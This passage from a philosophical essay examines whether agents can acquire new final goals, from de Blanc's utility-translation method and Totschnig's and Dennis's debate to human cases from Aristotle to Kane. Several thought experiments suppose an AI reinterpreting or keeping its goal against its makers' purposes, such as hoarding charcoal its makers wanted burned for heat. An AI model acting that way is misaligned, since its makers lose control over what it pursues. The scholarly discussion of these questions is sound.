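For each action x, let the matrix Tˣ contain the probabilities that x leads from one state to another, and let A contain the probabilities of each observation in each state. De Blanc looks for the maps that minimise

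Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program found the following map, with the probabilities rounded.

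| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Utility after translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that there is a weaker case for square 4, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square in the old corridor but don't in the new one. The procedure favours the right end because the agent can see when it is there, and a map that treated square 4 as the end would lead it to expect the wrong observations.

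The translation isn't perfect even here. If the agent steps right from the middle square, it always arrives at square 4. But if we use de Blanc's maps to predict that step through the old model, we get about an even chance that the agent arrives at square 5.

Under this procedure, the agent also cannot value anything it discovers more than the best state it already knew about, because each new value is an average of old ones. Suppose the agent had valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. After translation, the five squares would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the agent would still prefer the best old square to the new middle one.

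De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and only when the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It doesn't cover models that divide time differently, and it would take far too much computation for a large model. The program started with random guesses, improved them step by step, and reached several different maps that no small change could improve. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

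### When is the translated goal a new one?

Defenders of the finality argument can say that the AI still has the goal of storing phlogiston or making paperclips, and that only its understanding of what this involves has changed. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a learning AI will come to understand those words, so for all practical purposes the AI decides what its goal is. But unpredictability isn't enough to show that the AI decides its goal. Designers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, even though they gave it the goal of winning.

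A better test is whether someone who knew the old goal and the new facts could have worked out the translation. They could have for water. But the phlogiston AI's old goal and modern chemistry don't determine whether it should hoard fuel or heat the workshop, so something else must. If its makers had installed de Blanc's procedure, the AI would probably have hoarded fuel, because the procedure matches predictions regardless of purpose. The makers would then have supplied the rule that produced the new goal. If the AI had instead stopped at whichever map its random starting point led to, the new goal would have depended on chance, as with the flipped bit.

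Petersen discusses a design in which an AI gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one. Suppose the phlogiston AI gives the literal translation a probability of 0.2, the fuel translation 0.5 and the heating translation 0.3. On a cold night, keeping the charcoal is worth 1 under the fuel translation and 0 under the heating translation, while burning it is worth 0 under the fuel translation and 1 under the heating translation. Both options are worth 0 under the literal translation. Weighted by the probabilities, keeping the charcoal scores 0.5 and burning it scores 0.3. The AI can easily calculate these scores once it has the probabilities, but it can't get the probabilities from chemistry. As Petersen says, the design needs a criterion for what makes a utility function right, so it mostly replaces the original problem with that of finding the criterion.

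Petersen calls the underlying difficulty "Hume's dilemma". If an agent changes its final goal to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) again lists this as a problem for anyone who wants machines to learn their final values.

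In his earlier paper, Petersen suggests a way out. An agent could judge its goals by how well they cohere with each other and with its beliefs. For example, a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, and so is a goal of making paperclips from a substance the agent believes doesn't exist. Petersen thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. He also gives the example of Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money. We could say Scrooge found a better means to the happiness he had always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from acquiring a new goal.

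Coherence would count against the literal translation of the phlogiston goal, but hoarding fuel and heating the workshop both seem coherent. Petersen proposes that the AI would look to its makers' purposes. A program that can copy itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. He thinks it would likewise see its makers as earlier members of the same series and learn its goal from theirs. It would then learn from everyone else's goals in the same way, which he considers close to ethical reasoning. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically turn out ethical.

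It is doubtful that an AI would adopt its makers' purpose just because it learned what that purpose was. People can know why their great-grandparents founded the family business and still run it for other reasons. Similarly, an AI could understand that its makers wanted charcoal for heat and still hoard the charcoal.

If coherence did single out one translation, someone who knew everything the AI believed and wanted could have predicted it, as with the curator's rule about rare things. But the curator's rule is about what to protect, while coherence isn't about anything in particular. If Petersen is right that coherence isn't a goal, the AI's own thinking could have produced a goal that its earlier goals did not imply by themselves. If coherence leaves several translations open, it cannot explain why the AI chose the one it did.

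### Would an agent drop a goal it considered groundless?

Totschnig considers his argument about validity the stronger one, and calls it incontrovertible. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is supposed to serve some value or principle, and that a goal with no such basis is "irrelevant and moot". So it would pursue a goal that people gave it only if the goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

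Which values an AI would recognise depends on where values come from, and Totschnig lists four views. Objectivists think values are part of the world, and Kantians think they come from reason. On an evolutionary view, they come from the process that produced the agent. Subjectivists think they come from the agent's own will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is correct.

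It is easiest to imagine learning changing a final goal if objectivists are right. A blog article from Oxford University Press (2015) points out that every rational agent wants knowledge, since understanding the world helps with almost any goal. A superintelligence that tried to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this knowledge might change the desires of any rational agent. The article offers this only as a possibility, which depends on the discovery motivating the AI as well as informing it.

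The Kantian view has a similar gap. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly consistent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. If Gibbard is right, a Kantian has to show that reason requires more than consistency, and that a superintelligence would care about those further requirements.

The other two views give the AI less reason to change its goal. If values come from the process that produced an agent, a paperclip AI that examined its history would find engineers who wanted paperclips. If values come from the agent's will, the AI already wills that paperclips exist. It might realise that it is free to want something else, but it would also be free to keep wanting paperclips.

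A Humean can object to the whole argument on the grounds that knowing a goal has no basis need not weaken the desire to achieve it. A football fan may know that his club is no worthier than its rivals, and that he supports it only because he grew up nearby, and still go to every match. The same can be true of an agent with a utility function. If a paperclip AI learns that nothing justifies making paperclips, it still expects to make more of them by keeping its goal, so it carries on. It would stop only if it also cared about having justified goals, and a Humean would count that as another final goal.

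Totschnig's argument is more plausible if we think of a goal as an instruction. An employee who receives a pointless order may well ask what it is for and ignore it if there is no answer, but she judges the order by things she already cares about. A final goal is already one of the things the agent cares about, not an order it has yet to accept. Dung notes that opponents of the orthogonality thesis have to hold that moral knowledge and reasoning constrain an agent's final goals. Totschnig makes a similar assumption when he infers what an AI would do from what it would know about its goal.

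Some people lose a goal when they lose their reason for it. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her preferences around a different view of life. A nun who loses her faith might leave her convent, while another who loses hers just as completely might stay to look after the sick. Their beliefs about God don't explain the difference. So Totschnig is right that an agent might give up a goal it considers groundless, but he hasn't shown that every general intelligence would. He needs that stronger claim to conclude that fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded.

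### Does autonomy require a change of goal?

Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, responds to Totschnig's paper in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary published in the same journal, *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Dennis agrees that an AI's goal can change, but thinks this would happen mainly because real systems are imperfect. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so every agent works with a flawed one. An agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore do so by mistake.

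Dennis also expects real systems not to maximise expected utility. An agent with little time may settle for a good enough action, and a risk-averse one may accept a lower expected return. Such an agent might change its goal deliberately. Suppose an AI accepts any plan that it expects to produce at least 80 paperclips. It could keep its goal and make 100, or come to care only about staples while machines it has already set up make 85 paperclips. Both plans are acceptable under its old goal, so it may choose the staples plan simply because it considers that one first.

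Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could never broaden its concept of a paperclip, but she doesn't take this as proof that such a system is impossible. Her main disagreement is with Totschnig's definition of full autonomy. In her example, an AI with the fixed goal of serving humanity makes paperclips until people have enough, then switches to something more useful. Totschnig would probably say that this AI lacks full autonomy because it cannot change its highest goal. Dennis thinks many lay people would call it fully autonomous, and she sees no reason why a fixed utility function should rule out full autonomy if it is complex enough. The AI in her example never acquires a new final goal, though, since it makes paperclips only to serve humanity.

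She agrees with Totschnig that values matter in choosing goals, but questions his assumption that an AI would have to find its values for itself. If it did, people could not be sure of shaping them. If people could build the values in and describe them accurately, an AI might adopt and drop goals freely and still be friendly. It could then surprise everyone in the library by caring about a colony of moths and still be applying values its makers had given it.

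## How do people come to have new final ends?

People often acquire new final goals. A man who took up gardening on his doctor's advice may come to garden for its own sake, and a woman who never thought about having children may later devote twenty years to raising one. Philosophers disagree about how this happens. In most accounts, an earlier motive helps produce the new end, so it matters whether that motive already contained the end and whether it persists afterwards.

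### Deliberating about ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems to deny that people can reason their way to a new end. He writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes his end for granted and works back from it to something he can do now. Aristotle adds that deliberation cannot go on forever.

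Aristotle's examples don't show that people can never deliberate about their ends. A doctor treating a patient doesn't ask whether to heal, but she may have asked whether to become a doctor before medical school, and she may ask whether to remain one at fifty. Each deliberation has to take something for granted, but it need not be the same thing every time.

Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) is a reply to Aristotle. Kolnai thought that finding the most efficient route to a fixed end is closer to calculation, and that people really deliberate when their options affect several things they care about. A doctor choosing between a painful treatment that prolongs life and a gentler one that doesn't is weighing one end against another. But she already valued long life and freedom from pain, so weighing them can change her priorities without giving her a new end.

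Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that "means" is too narrow a translation of Aristotle's phrase, which covers whatever is "toward the end". Some of these things are instruments, such as a cloak for keeping warm or a drug for relieving pain. Others are constituents of the end, so having them at least partly achieves it. A two-mile run, for example, is itself exercise. Wiggins thinks that working out what an end consists of is partly an intellectual problem, so reasoning can shape the end itself.

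### Making a vague end definite

People can come to have a new final end by making a vague one more specific, which philosophers call specification. Suppose Nadia wants to be a good daughter to her father, who is eighty and lives alone. Her end is too vague for her to know what to do. She could move him into her house, pay for a nurse or phone him every evening. She tries moving him in, sees how much he hates being looked after, and concludes that being a good daughter to him means helping him run his own life.

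*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) presents specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing an action from a rule. To deduce what to do, Nadia would have needed a rule without exceptions, such as "always do whatever keeps your father safest", and she never accepted one. Her end held only in general, so she had room to fill in details. Roughly, a narrower end specifies a wider one if anything that satisfies the narrower end would also satisfy the wider one, and if the details it adds about what, when, how or for whom are relevant to the wider one.

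Richardson recognises that an opponent might accept that people modify their ends while they deliberate, but deny that this makes one modification more rational than another. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he answers that a person should specify an end so as to get the best fit among all her ends, and that trained perception of the situation helps her notice which of them are at stake. Nadia also cares about her job and her father's dignity, and moving him in would damage both, while helping him run his own life would damage neither.

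Nadia's narrower end is final, since she helps her father for his sake. It is harder to say whether it is new. If one specification fits best, anyone who knew her other ends and the facts about her father could have worked it out, as with the curator's rule about rare things. If several fit equally well, how well this one fits cannot explain why she chose it. She also still wants to be a good daughter, and the narrower end is an interpretation of that wish.

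An end's fit with a person's other values may not be enough to make her adopt it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, imagines a feminist who is indifferent to a certain kind of political activism and concludes that, given her other values, she ought to care about it. She now believes she ought to value activism, but she may remain as indifferent to it as before.

Specification might also apply to a person's most basic ends. In *Ultimate ends*, Richardson (1994) considers the suspicion that only philosophers deliberate about such ends, and answers it with long fictional examples of people whose practical decisions lead them to reconsider what they ultimately live for. His characters start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and he accepts that he has to answer a charge of circularity. These starting commitments also make the examples poor evidence of new ends,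 because someone who moves from a broad liberal outlook to a more definite liberal ideal may only have spelled out what she already believed.

### Choosing a final end for a reason

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to value being a surgeon for its own sake. Schmidtz uses her story to introduce what he calls maieutic ends, after the Greek word for midwifery. These are ends that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Kate's wish to settle on a career is an example, because she satisfies it by acquiring the goals that make up a particular career.

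Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but surgery can still be a final end for her. Choosing surgery satisfied her wish to settle on a career, so she no longer has that wish to pursue, and it isn't why she operates on people. If she had instead become a surgeon only for the prestige, surgery would lose its point once she stopped caring about prestige.

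One could object that Kate still values having a career, and that this is what really motivates her. Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal. He values his car all the time, but catching it becomes a goal only if it starts rolling downhill. He also says that he may have cultivated his love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he sees no reason to expect that it must disappear when he retires. Whether people keep pursuing ends for their original reasons is a psychological question that the definition of a final end doesn't settle.

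The objection is stronger against what Schmidtz calls the overarching maieutic end, that of finding things to live for. Nobody satisfies this end once and for all, so Kate might be devoted to her husband only as a way of having someone to live for. Schmidtz shows that she needn't be by imagining that her husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion were only a means, it should end once it stopped giving her something to live for, and she should look for a replacement. But she grieves for him in particular, and her grief may keep her from looking for anyone else. Her devotion arose partly from a general need but came to be independent of it.

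Frankfurt (2009) argues in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* that final ends are useful to have, even though people normally call something useful when it serves an end. Without final ends, a person would have nothing worthwhile to do, and her life would be empty and boring. It follows that the most valuable end isn't always the most useful one to have. Schmidtz quotes an example in which someone could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity.

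A final end is useful in this way only to someone who cares about it for its own sake. A researcher who wanted to cure malaria just to fill her days would be sorry to hear that somebody else had found a cure. So the usefulness of an end can be a reason to acquire it, but it can't be someone's only reason for pursuing it once they have it.

The AI in the game with Alice also had a reason to acquire a new final goal, but its old goal and the payoffs determined which one. Kate's wish for a career did not determine her new final goal, since becoming an astronaut or a jazz guitarist would also have satisfied it.

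Kate can still compare these careers. Schmidtz suggests looking for ends that suit her talents, make other people depend on her, and are demanding without being overwhelming. People who build model ships, for instance, would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. Kate's friends find her guitar playing intolerable, so music would never give her a sense of competence. To the extent that these considerations decide the matter, her new end does follow from older ones, including the wish to be good at what she does, which she never chose.

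People sometimes come to have a new final end without deciding to. Schmidtz compares Kate, who is choosing a career, with someone who needs a car and cannot rank the ones on offer. At some point it becomes clearly better to buy one than to keep looking. Kate may likewise have good reason to pick a career without having a decisive reason to pick surgery, and then hope to grow into it. Her devotion develops through years of practice rather than by an act of will. Her initial choice may be little better than picking the first item on a list, but operating on patients, learning what they need and finding that she is good at it give her reasons to value surgery that she did not have when she chose it.

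Kate is therefore a fairly good candidate for someone who creates a final end from scratch in the modest sense, though not in the strict one. She still has her wish to find things to live for, which Schmidtz traces to the desire to survive, because people with something to live for are more likely to stay alive. He adds that survival then becomes valuable as a means to their new ends. He compares the original desire to a launching pad, which a rocket needs but leaves behind. He argues that choosing final ends can be rational because the choice serves a further end, but he notes that this doesn't show that the ends themselves are rational.

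It also doesn't help someone who cares about nothing. In a passage Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt argues that a person cannot begin to ask how to live unless he already cares about some things. Schmidtz broadly agrees, but points out that those first concerns may later change or disappear, as childhood concerns do.

### Means that become ends

Kate wanted a career before she chose surgery, but people also acquire final ends without looking for any. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observes that people first want money for what it can buy. Because they associate it with so many pleasures, some come to want the money itself, and may want to keep it more than to spend it. Mill thinks people come to love virtue in a similar way. A child may tell the truth to avoid punishment and grow into an adult who values honesty for its own sake.

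Mill argues that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so the miser, who wants money for its own sake, looks like a counterexample. Mill answers that money has become part of the miser's happiness. If so, the miser still has his old final end, which now includes money. But if "happiness" includes whatever a person comes to want for its own sake, no miser could be a counterexample. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors had the same weakness, because he could describe any new goal as part of a broader old one.

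Taken at face value, the miser's love of money is both final and new. He first wanted money for food and comfort, and now he goes cold and hungry to keep it. His earlier ends don't imply this new one and even count against it. But the goal came from repeated association rather than from his own thinking, much as a skewed set of training examples might leave the library AI valuing undamaged moths.

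The psychologist Gordon Allport generalised the idea in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). One of his examples is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. He is now a rich banker and doesn't need the wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever. Allport concludes that an adult's motive can grow out of an earlier one and no longer depend on it, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer sustains it.

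A sceptic can always suggest that some earlier motive survives, perhaps that the banker misses his shipmates or being young. We could test whether his shipmates are what he misses by seeing if he is content to meet them on land. He may also have only a habit, as a retired postman may go on waking at five without valuing it. The banker's longing looks more like an end if he acts on it in ways he never practised as a sailor, such as buying a boat and learning to race it.

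Functional autonomy matters for the claim that all goals are inherited, because it separates what caused a goal from what keeps it going. The banker came to love the sea because he needed wages, but if Allport is right, that need plays no part in his love of it now. So an end can grow out of an earlier motive without serving it. But the banker's own thinking probably played little part in the change, so he didn't create this end from scratch, even in the modest sense.

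People can also use this process deliberately, which Callard calls self-cultivation. Her example is someone who values health and joins a gym, expecting to develop a taste for exercise. This person plays a more active part in acquiring her end than the miser did, but the end is less original because she chose which taste to acquire based on her concern for health.

### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

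Elijah Millgram thinks people can discover new ends by a kind of induction. Suppose Maria moves to Lisbon and walks home along the river. She enjoys it, and enjoys it again in bad weather and when she is tired. She concludes that walking by the river is worth doing for its own sake. She had no such goal before and wasn't looking for one. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram argues that people can find out which things are intrinsically desirable by attending to pleasure. He later called this kind of learning practical induction, and argued that agents need it because goals formed in familiar circumstances may guide them badly in new ones.

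A Humean will say that Maria always wanted pleasure and has found another way to get it. Millgram regards pleasure as a sign that something is desirable, not as the goal. Similarly, people who check a sum usually end up feeling sure of the answer, but they don't check it in order to feel sure. If Maria would rather have the river than a pill that gave her the same pleasure at home, then pleasure led her to an end that isn't just pleasure.

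Maria's goal is final, and her earlier goals did not imply it. She also reached it by thinking about her experience, so it seems to be from scratch in the modest sense. Hume could accept all of this and still deny that Maria discovered anything, or that a neighbour who finds the river dull is mistaken. Millgram needs the stronger claim that her pleasure is evidence of what is worth wanting.

This kind of learning requires that Maria can already enjoy the river. Callard uses the word "aspiration" for trying to value something one cannot yet fully appreciate. Her main example is someone who wants to love classical music. She pinches herself to stay awake at a concert, agrees to meet a friend there so she won't go to the cinema instead, and works for her teacher's approval. Someone who already loved music wouldn't need to do any of this, but the aspirant has an inkling that there is something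 in music she hasn't grasped.

Callard offers aspiration as the way out of a dilemma that she adapts from Galen Strawson, a philosopher who doubts that people can create themselves. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out their consequences. If it doesn't, it must have come from accident or outside influence, and she hasn't changed herself. To escape, one has to satisfy two requirements:

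- *Continuity*: the standards that apply to the earlier self and those that apply to the later self must depend on each other in some way.
- *Novelty*: the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values.

These conflict only if the later self has to get its standards from the earlier one. Callard argues that the earlier self gets its standards from the later one. The would-be music lover judges herself by the standard of the person she is trying to become, and pinching herself makes sense only as a step towards listening without having to. Her present, imperfect grasp of music causes her efforts, and the value she will later appreciate makes them worthwhile, so the account doesn't require the future to cause the past.

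Aspiration also differs from specification, which means working out the details of an end one already has. Someone planning an entertaining evening may not know whether she wants a party or a quiet dinner, but she knows she wants to enjoy herself, so she finishes her work in the afternoon either way. The aspiring listener cannot separate what she knows about her end from what she doesn't. She can't tell whether she is listening well, so she has to rely on people who already love music.

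Callard contrasts such people with a banker from one of Jean Hampton's examples. The banker had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. This took courage, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* describes aspirants as acting on proleptic reasons, which anticipate a value they cannot yet fully appreciate. On this view, Williams was wrong to tie all of a person's reasons to her existing motives, since learning a new value isn't a way of satisfying the values she already has.

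It isn't clear that we need a special kind of reason. The listener may want to please her teacher and may be curious about what other people hear in Brahms, and together these ordinary desires could explain everything she does. Wanting to please the teacher wouldn't be enough on its own, because then praise would satisfy her and she might never mind being bored. Curiosity is a better candidate, since it could keep her listening until she hears what the others hear. But even if curiosity explains her efforts, it doesn't contain a love of Brahms, any more than Kate's wish for a career contained surgery, so that love could still be a new end in the modest sense.

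Aspiration also suggests a different way to understand Bostrom's example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that people approach parenthood gradually. They imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children, and deciding to go ahead is only one step in a longer change. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* points out that this conflicts with accounts in which a person first decides to be transformed and the transformation then unfolds by itself. If Callard is right, the prospective parent may already have begun to acquire the new end when she decides, so she need not judge the change only by her old ends.

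Other people supply much of what an aspirant comes to value. The listener did not invent classical music, and her teacher tells her what to listen for. In the ultimatum case, the kidnapper also supplied the content of the AI's new goal, which counted against saying that the AI had originated it. The two cases differ only in degree. The AI could install the goal the kidnapper dictated without understanding its appeal, whereas the listener has to learn to hear for herself what her teacher describes. But a teacher who controlled everything she heard and rewarded every sign of pleasure would be closer to the kidnapper.

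### Choosing when reasons run out

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people must sometimes choose their ends when no prior reason settles the choice. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he describes a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The Germans had killed the student's brother, and his mother lived only for her remaining son. The student could stay with her or leave for England to join the Free French.

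Sartre argues that no moral theory could settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight. Christian charity required the student to love his neighbour, but didn't settle whether to help his mother or his fellow fighters. Kant forbade treating people merely as means, but the student might do that to his mother by leaving or to the fighters by staying. He couldn't consult his feelings, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Even choosing an adviser would partly mean choosing the advice. So Sartre told him that he was free and had to invent his answer.

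Charles Taylor objects in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that the example works only because the student did not invent the claims on him. He is torn because his mother's need and his country's occupation already matter. If his choice created such claims, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that one of them didn't matter, or make going out for ice cream an equally agonising choice. Taylor accepts that someone may have to choose between two serious claims without a way of ranking them. But he thinks a person who chose without regard to anything he took to matter would just be following an inclination, and we could no longer say he chose for a reason.

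Callard also argues that if the student already cared deeply about both his mother and his country, either choice would develop a value he already had, and we would have to look further back to find where that value came from. So his choice may be entirely his own without giving him a new final end. If he had cared about neither, the end he chose would have been new, but as arbitrary as the flipped bit.

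Joseph Raz suggests that even a choice that starts from existing concerns can add something, because people who embrace a goal create reasons they didn't have before, much as they do by making a promise. In an example that Callard quotes, a father promises his son fireworks. They are dangerous, so perhaps he should not have promised, but he may now have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise. Either he had an earlier reason, which also needs explaining, or he had none.

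Ruth Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) gives a more detailed account of how this might work. It distinguishes given reasons, which the facts provide, from reasons that people create by committing themselves. It argues that people can create reasons only when their given reasons don't settle a choice, which can happen even if the options aren't equally good. Suppose Kate can't say whether surgery or law is the better career. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for surgeons would make surgery the better choice, but Kate may find that the extra money leaves her just as undecided. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Kate can then put her will behind some feature of surgery, such as working with her hands, and make it a reason for her to become a surgeon.

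If Chang is right, Kate's commitment comes from her more directly than the miser's love of money came from him, and it gives her a special reason to persist with surgery as soon as she makes it. In Schmidtz's version of her story, she merely picks surgery and hopes to grow into it, so she has no such reason until her devotion develops.

Chang still has to explain why Kate committed herself to surgery rather than law. If something about surgery decided it, Kate's given reasons had not run out. If nothing did, it is hard to see how her commitment differs from tossing a coin and then taking the result seriously. Chang would answer that a coin toss happens to Kate, whereas she makes a commitment herself. That answer makes Kate responsible for committing to surgery but doesn't explain why she did.

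A commitment of this kind can produce a final end. Someone who commits himself to another person, for example, has reason from then on to promote her interests for her own sake. But the content of the end is rarely new, because people commit themselves to things they already see some point in. Sartre's student might create a decisive reason to stay with his mother by committing himself to her, but he already loved her when he asked for advice.

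## Is every goal inherited from something the agent did not choose?

Kate, Maria and Sartre's student all started with something they had not chosen. Kate wanted a career, Maria could enjoy a river, and the student loved his mother. We can ask what caused each of these, then what caused that, and so on. Many people conclude from this regress of origin that no agent really makes a goal of its own.

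### Strawson's argument, adapted to goals

The best-known argument of this kind is about moral responsibility. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument. People act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for how they are, so they would have to have chosen it. But choosing how to be requires preferences or ideals, and people would have to have chosen those too, using still earlier ones. Strawson concludes that nobody is ever ultimately responsible for anything. He means the kind of responsibility that would have to exist for eternal punishment in hell even to make sense as just.

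A similar argument applies to final goals:

1. When an agent chooses a final goal for a reason, which goal it chooses depends on how it already is, including its standards, tastes and ways of thinking.
2. If the goal is to come from the agent's choices alone, the agent must have chosen those features too.
3. It could choose them for a reason only by standards it already had.
4. It must have chosen those standards as well, by earlier ones, and so on.
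5. No agent has made infinitely many choices.
6. So no agent has chosen, for a reason, a final goal that comes from its own choices alone.

Suppose the library AI has made a million choices a second for ten years. One of those choices still came first. If the AI made that choice for a reason, it used standards it had not chosen.

Strawson's argument has counterparts to steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. It also needs the premise that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for how they are. Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, reject this premise. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense partly supports it and partly contradicts it. Neither objection affects the argument about goals, because that argument leaves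 open what anyone deserves. A nurse might deserve credit for her compassion even if she got all of it from her parents.

Step 2, which replaces the premise about responsibility, only spells out what "from the agent's choices alone" means. That phrase is close to the strict sense of "from scratch", so the argument mainly confirms that no agent can have a reason for choosing a goal from scratch in that sense. It doesn't show that agents can't change. Strawson accepts that people sometimes change themselves, but thinks heredity and earlier experience determine how they try and how far they succeed, except where chance plays a part.

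### Earlier goals and unchosen causes

People can easily confuse the claim that every goal comes from something unchosen with the claim that every goal comes from an earlier goal. For example, someone might argue that an AI can't have a final goal unless its makers wanted something that led to it.

If there was a time before anything had goals, the first goals cannot have come from earlier ones. Natural selection produced animals with goals, although it has no goals or foresight itself. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, contrasts it with intelligent planning in this respect. A religious believer may instead trace human goals to God's purposes, but then those purposes didn't come from an earlier goal. Every person with goals also developed from a fertilised egg that had none.

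This doesn't refute the finality argument, which is about goals an agent deliberately adopts, because no animal adopted its first goal deliberately. But it means that an AI could come to value moths even if neither it nor its makers had ever wanted anything that led to this.

The claim that every goal comes from something unchosen is harder to reject. People don't choose the genes or early experiences that make them able to want things. An AI likewise doesn't choose its original design or the first examples its makers train it on.

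### No argument can move a rock

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a mind needs before an argument can affect it. He starts with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which the Tortoise shows Achilles two premises about a triangle and the conclusion that follows, and asks about someone who accepts the premises but not the step to the conclusion. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise then supposes that he accepts all three and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Adding more premises will never help, because drawing an inference is something a mind does, not another belief. Nagel relied on the same point when he argued that Maria could pass from a future reason to a present motive without an extra desire.

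Yudkowsky applies this to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It may infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing. To act, it also needs a process that takes it from "X is fuzzle" to doing X. Persuading it that minds with such a process are more fuzzle would help only if it already tended to rewrite itself in whatever way it considered more fuzzle. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must be "created already in motion", and that nobody can argue a rock into doing anything.

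The process can start because of how the mind's parts are connected, just as a doorbell rings when someone presses the button. One reader objected that it would need a second process to start it, and a third to start the second, but this treats the process as a rule that the mind has to look up. A rock can become a computer, as another reader suggested, since computer chips contain silicon. However, somebody has to rebuild the rock, because it can't respond to reasoning.

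A mind has to start with something, but that can be less than a final goal. A process that leads from believing "X is fuzzle" to doing X leaves open which things are fuzzle. The mind also needs a belief that some particular thing is fuzzle, and because of the is-ought gap, facts about trains and toddlers don't entail one. It could start with such a belief, which would be much like a built-in goal, or with a tendency to respond to certain things, like Hume's faculty of taste.

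A tendency of this kind can lead to many different goals. Suppose the library AI tends to become attached to whatever it studies closely. It could have come to value moths, beetles or medieval bookbindings, depending on what it found in the building. The AI didn't choose this tendency, but a concern for moths wasn't already part of it.

### Choices that nothing determines

One way to resist the regress is to reject step 1 and say that some choices don't depend entirely on how the agent already is. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, defines free will as the power to be the "ultimate creator and sustainer" of one's own ends. He agrees that this would require an endless series of past actions unless some of them had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls actions without such a cause or motive self-forming actions, and thinks people form their characters through them.

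In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and get help, but she also wants to get to her meeting. Kane suggests that two networks of neurons, one for each motive, interfere with each other. This conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events, so it is undetermined which network will prevail. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded at something she was trying to do, for a reason she accepts.

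Strawson objected that, on an earlier version of this theory, a person whose character improved in this way would merely be lucky. If her existing character shapes her effort and chance determines the rest, it is hard to see what she contributes beyond the character she already had.

Kane answers that chance can be an obstacle to an action without making it any less the agent's own. Suppose a man swings his arm to smash his wife's glass table, but undetermined events in his nerves might weaken the blow. If the table breaks, he can't blame chance. Kane also imagines three assassins whose chances of hitting their targets are 50%, 80% and 100%. If all three succeed, they are equally guilty.

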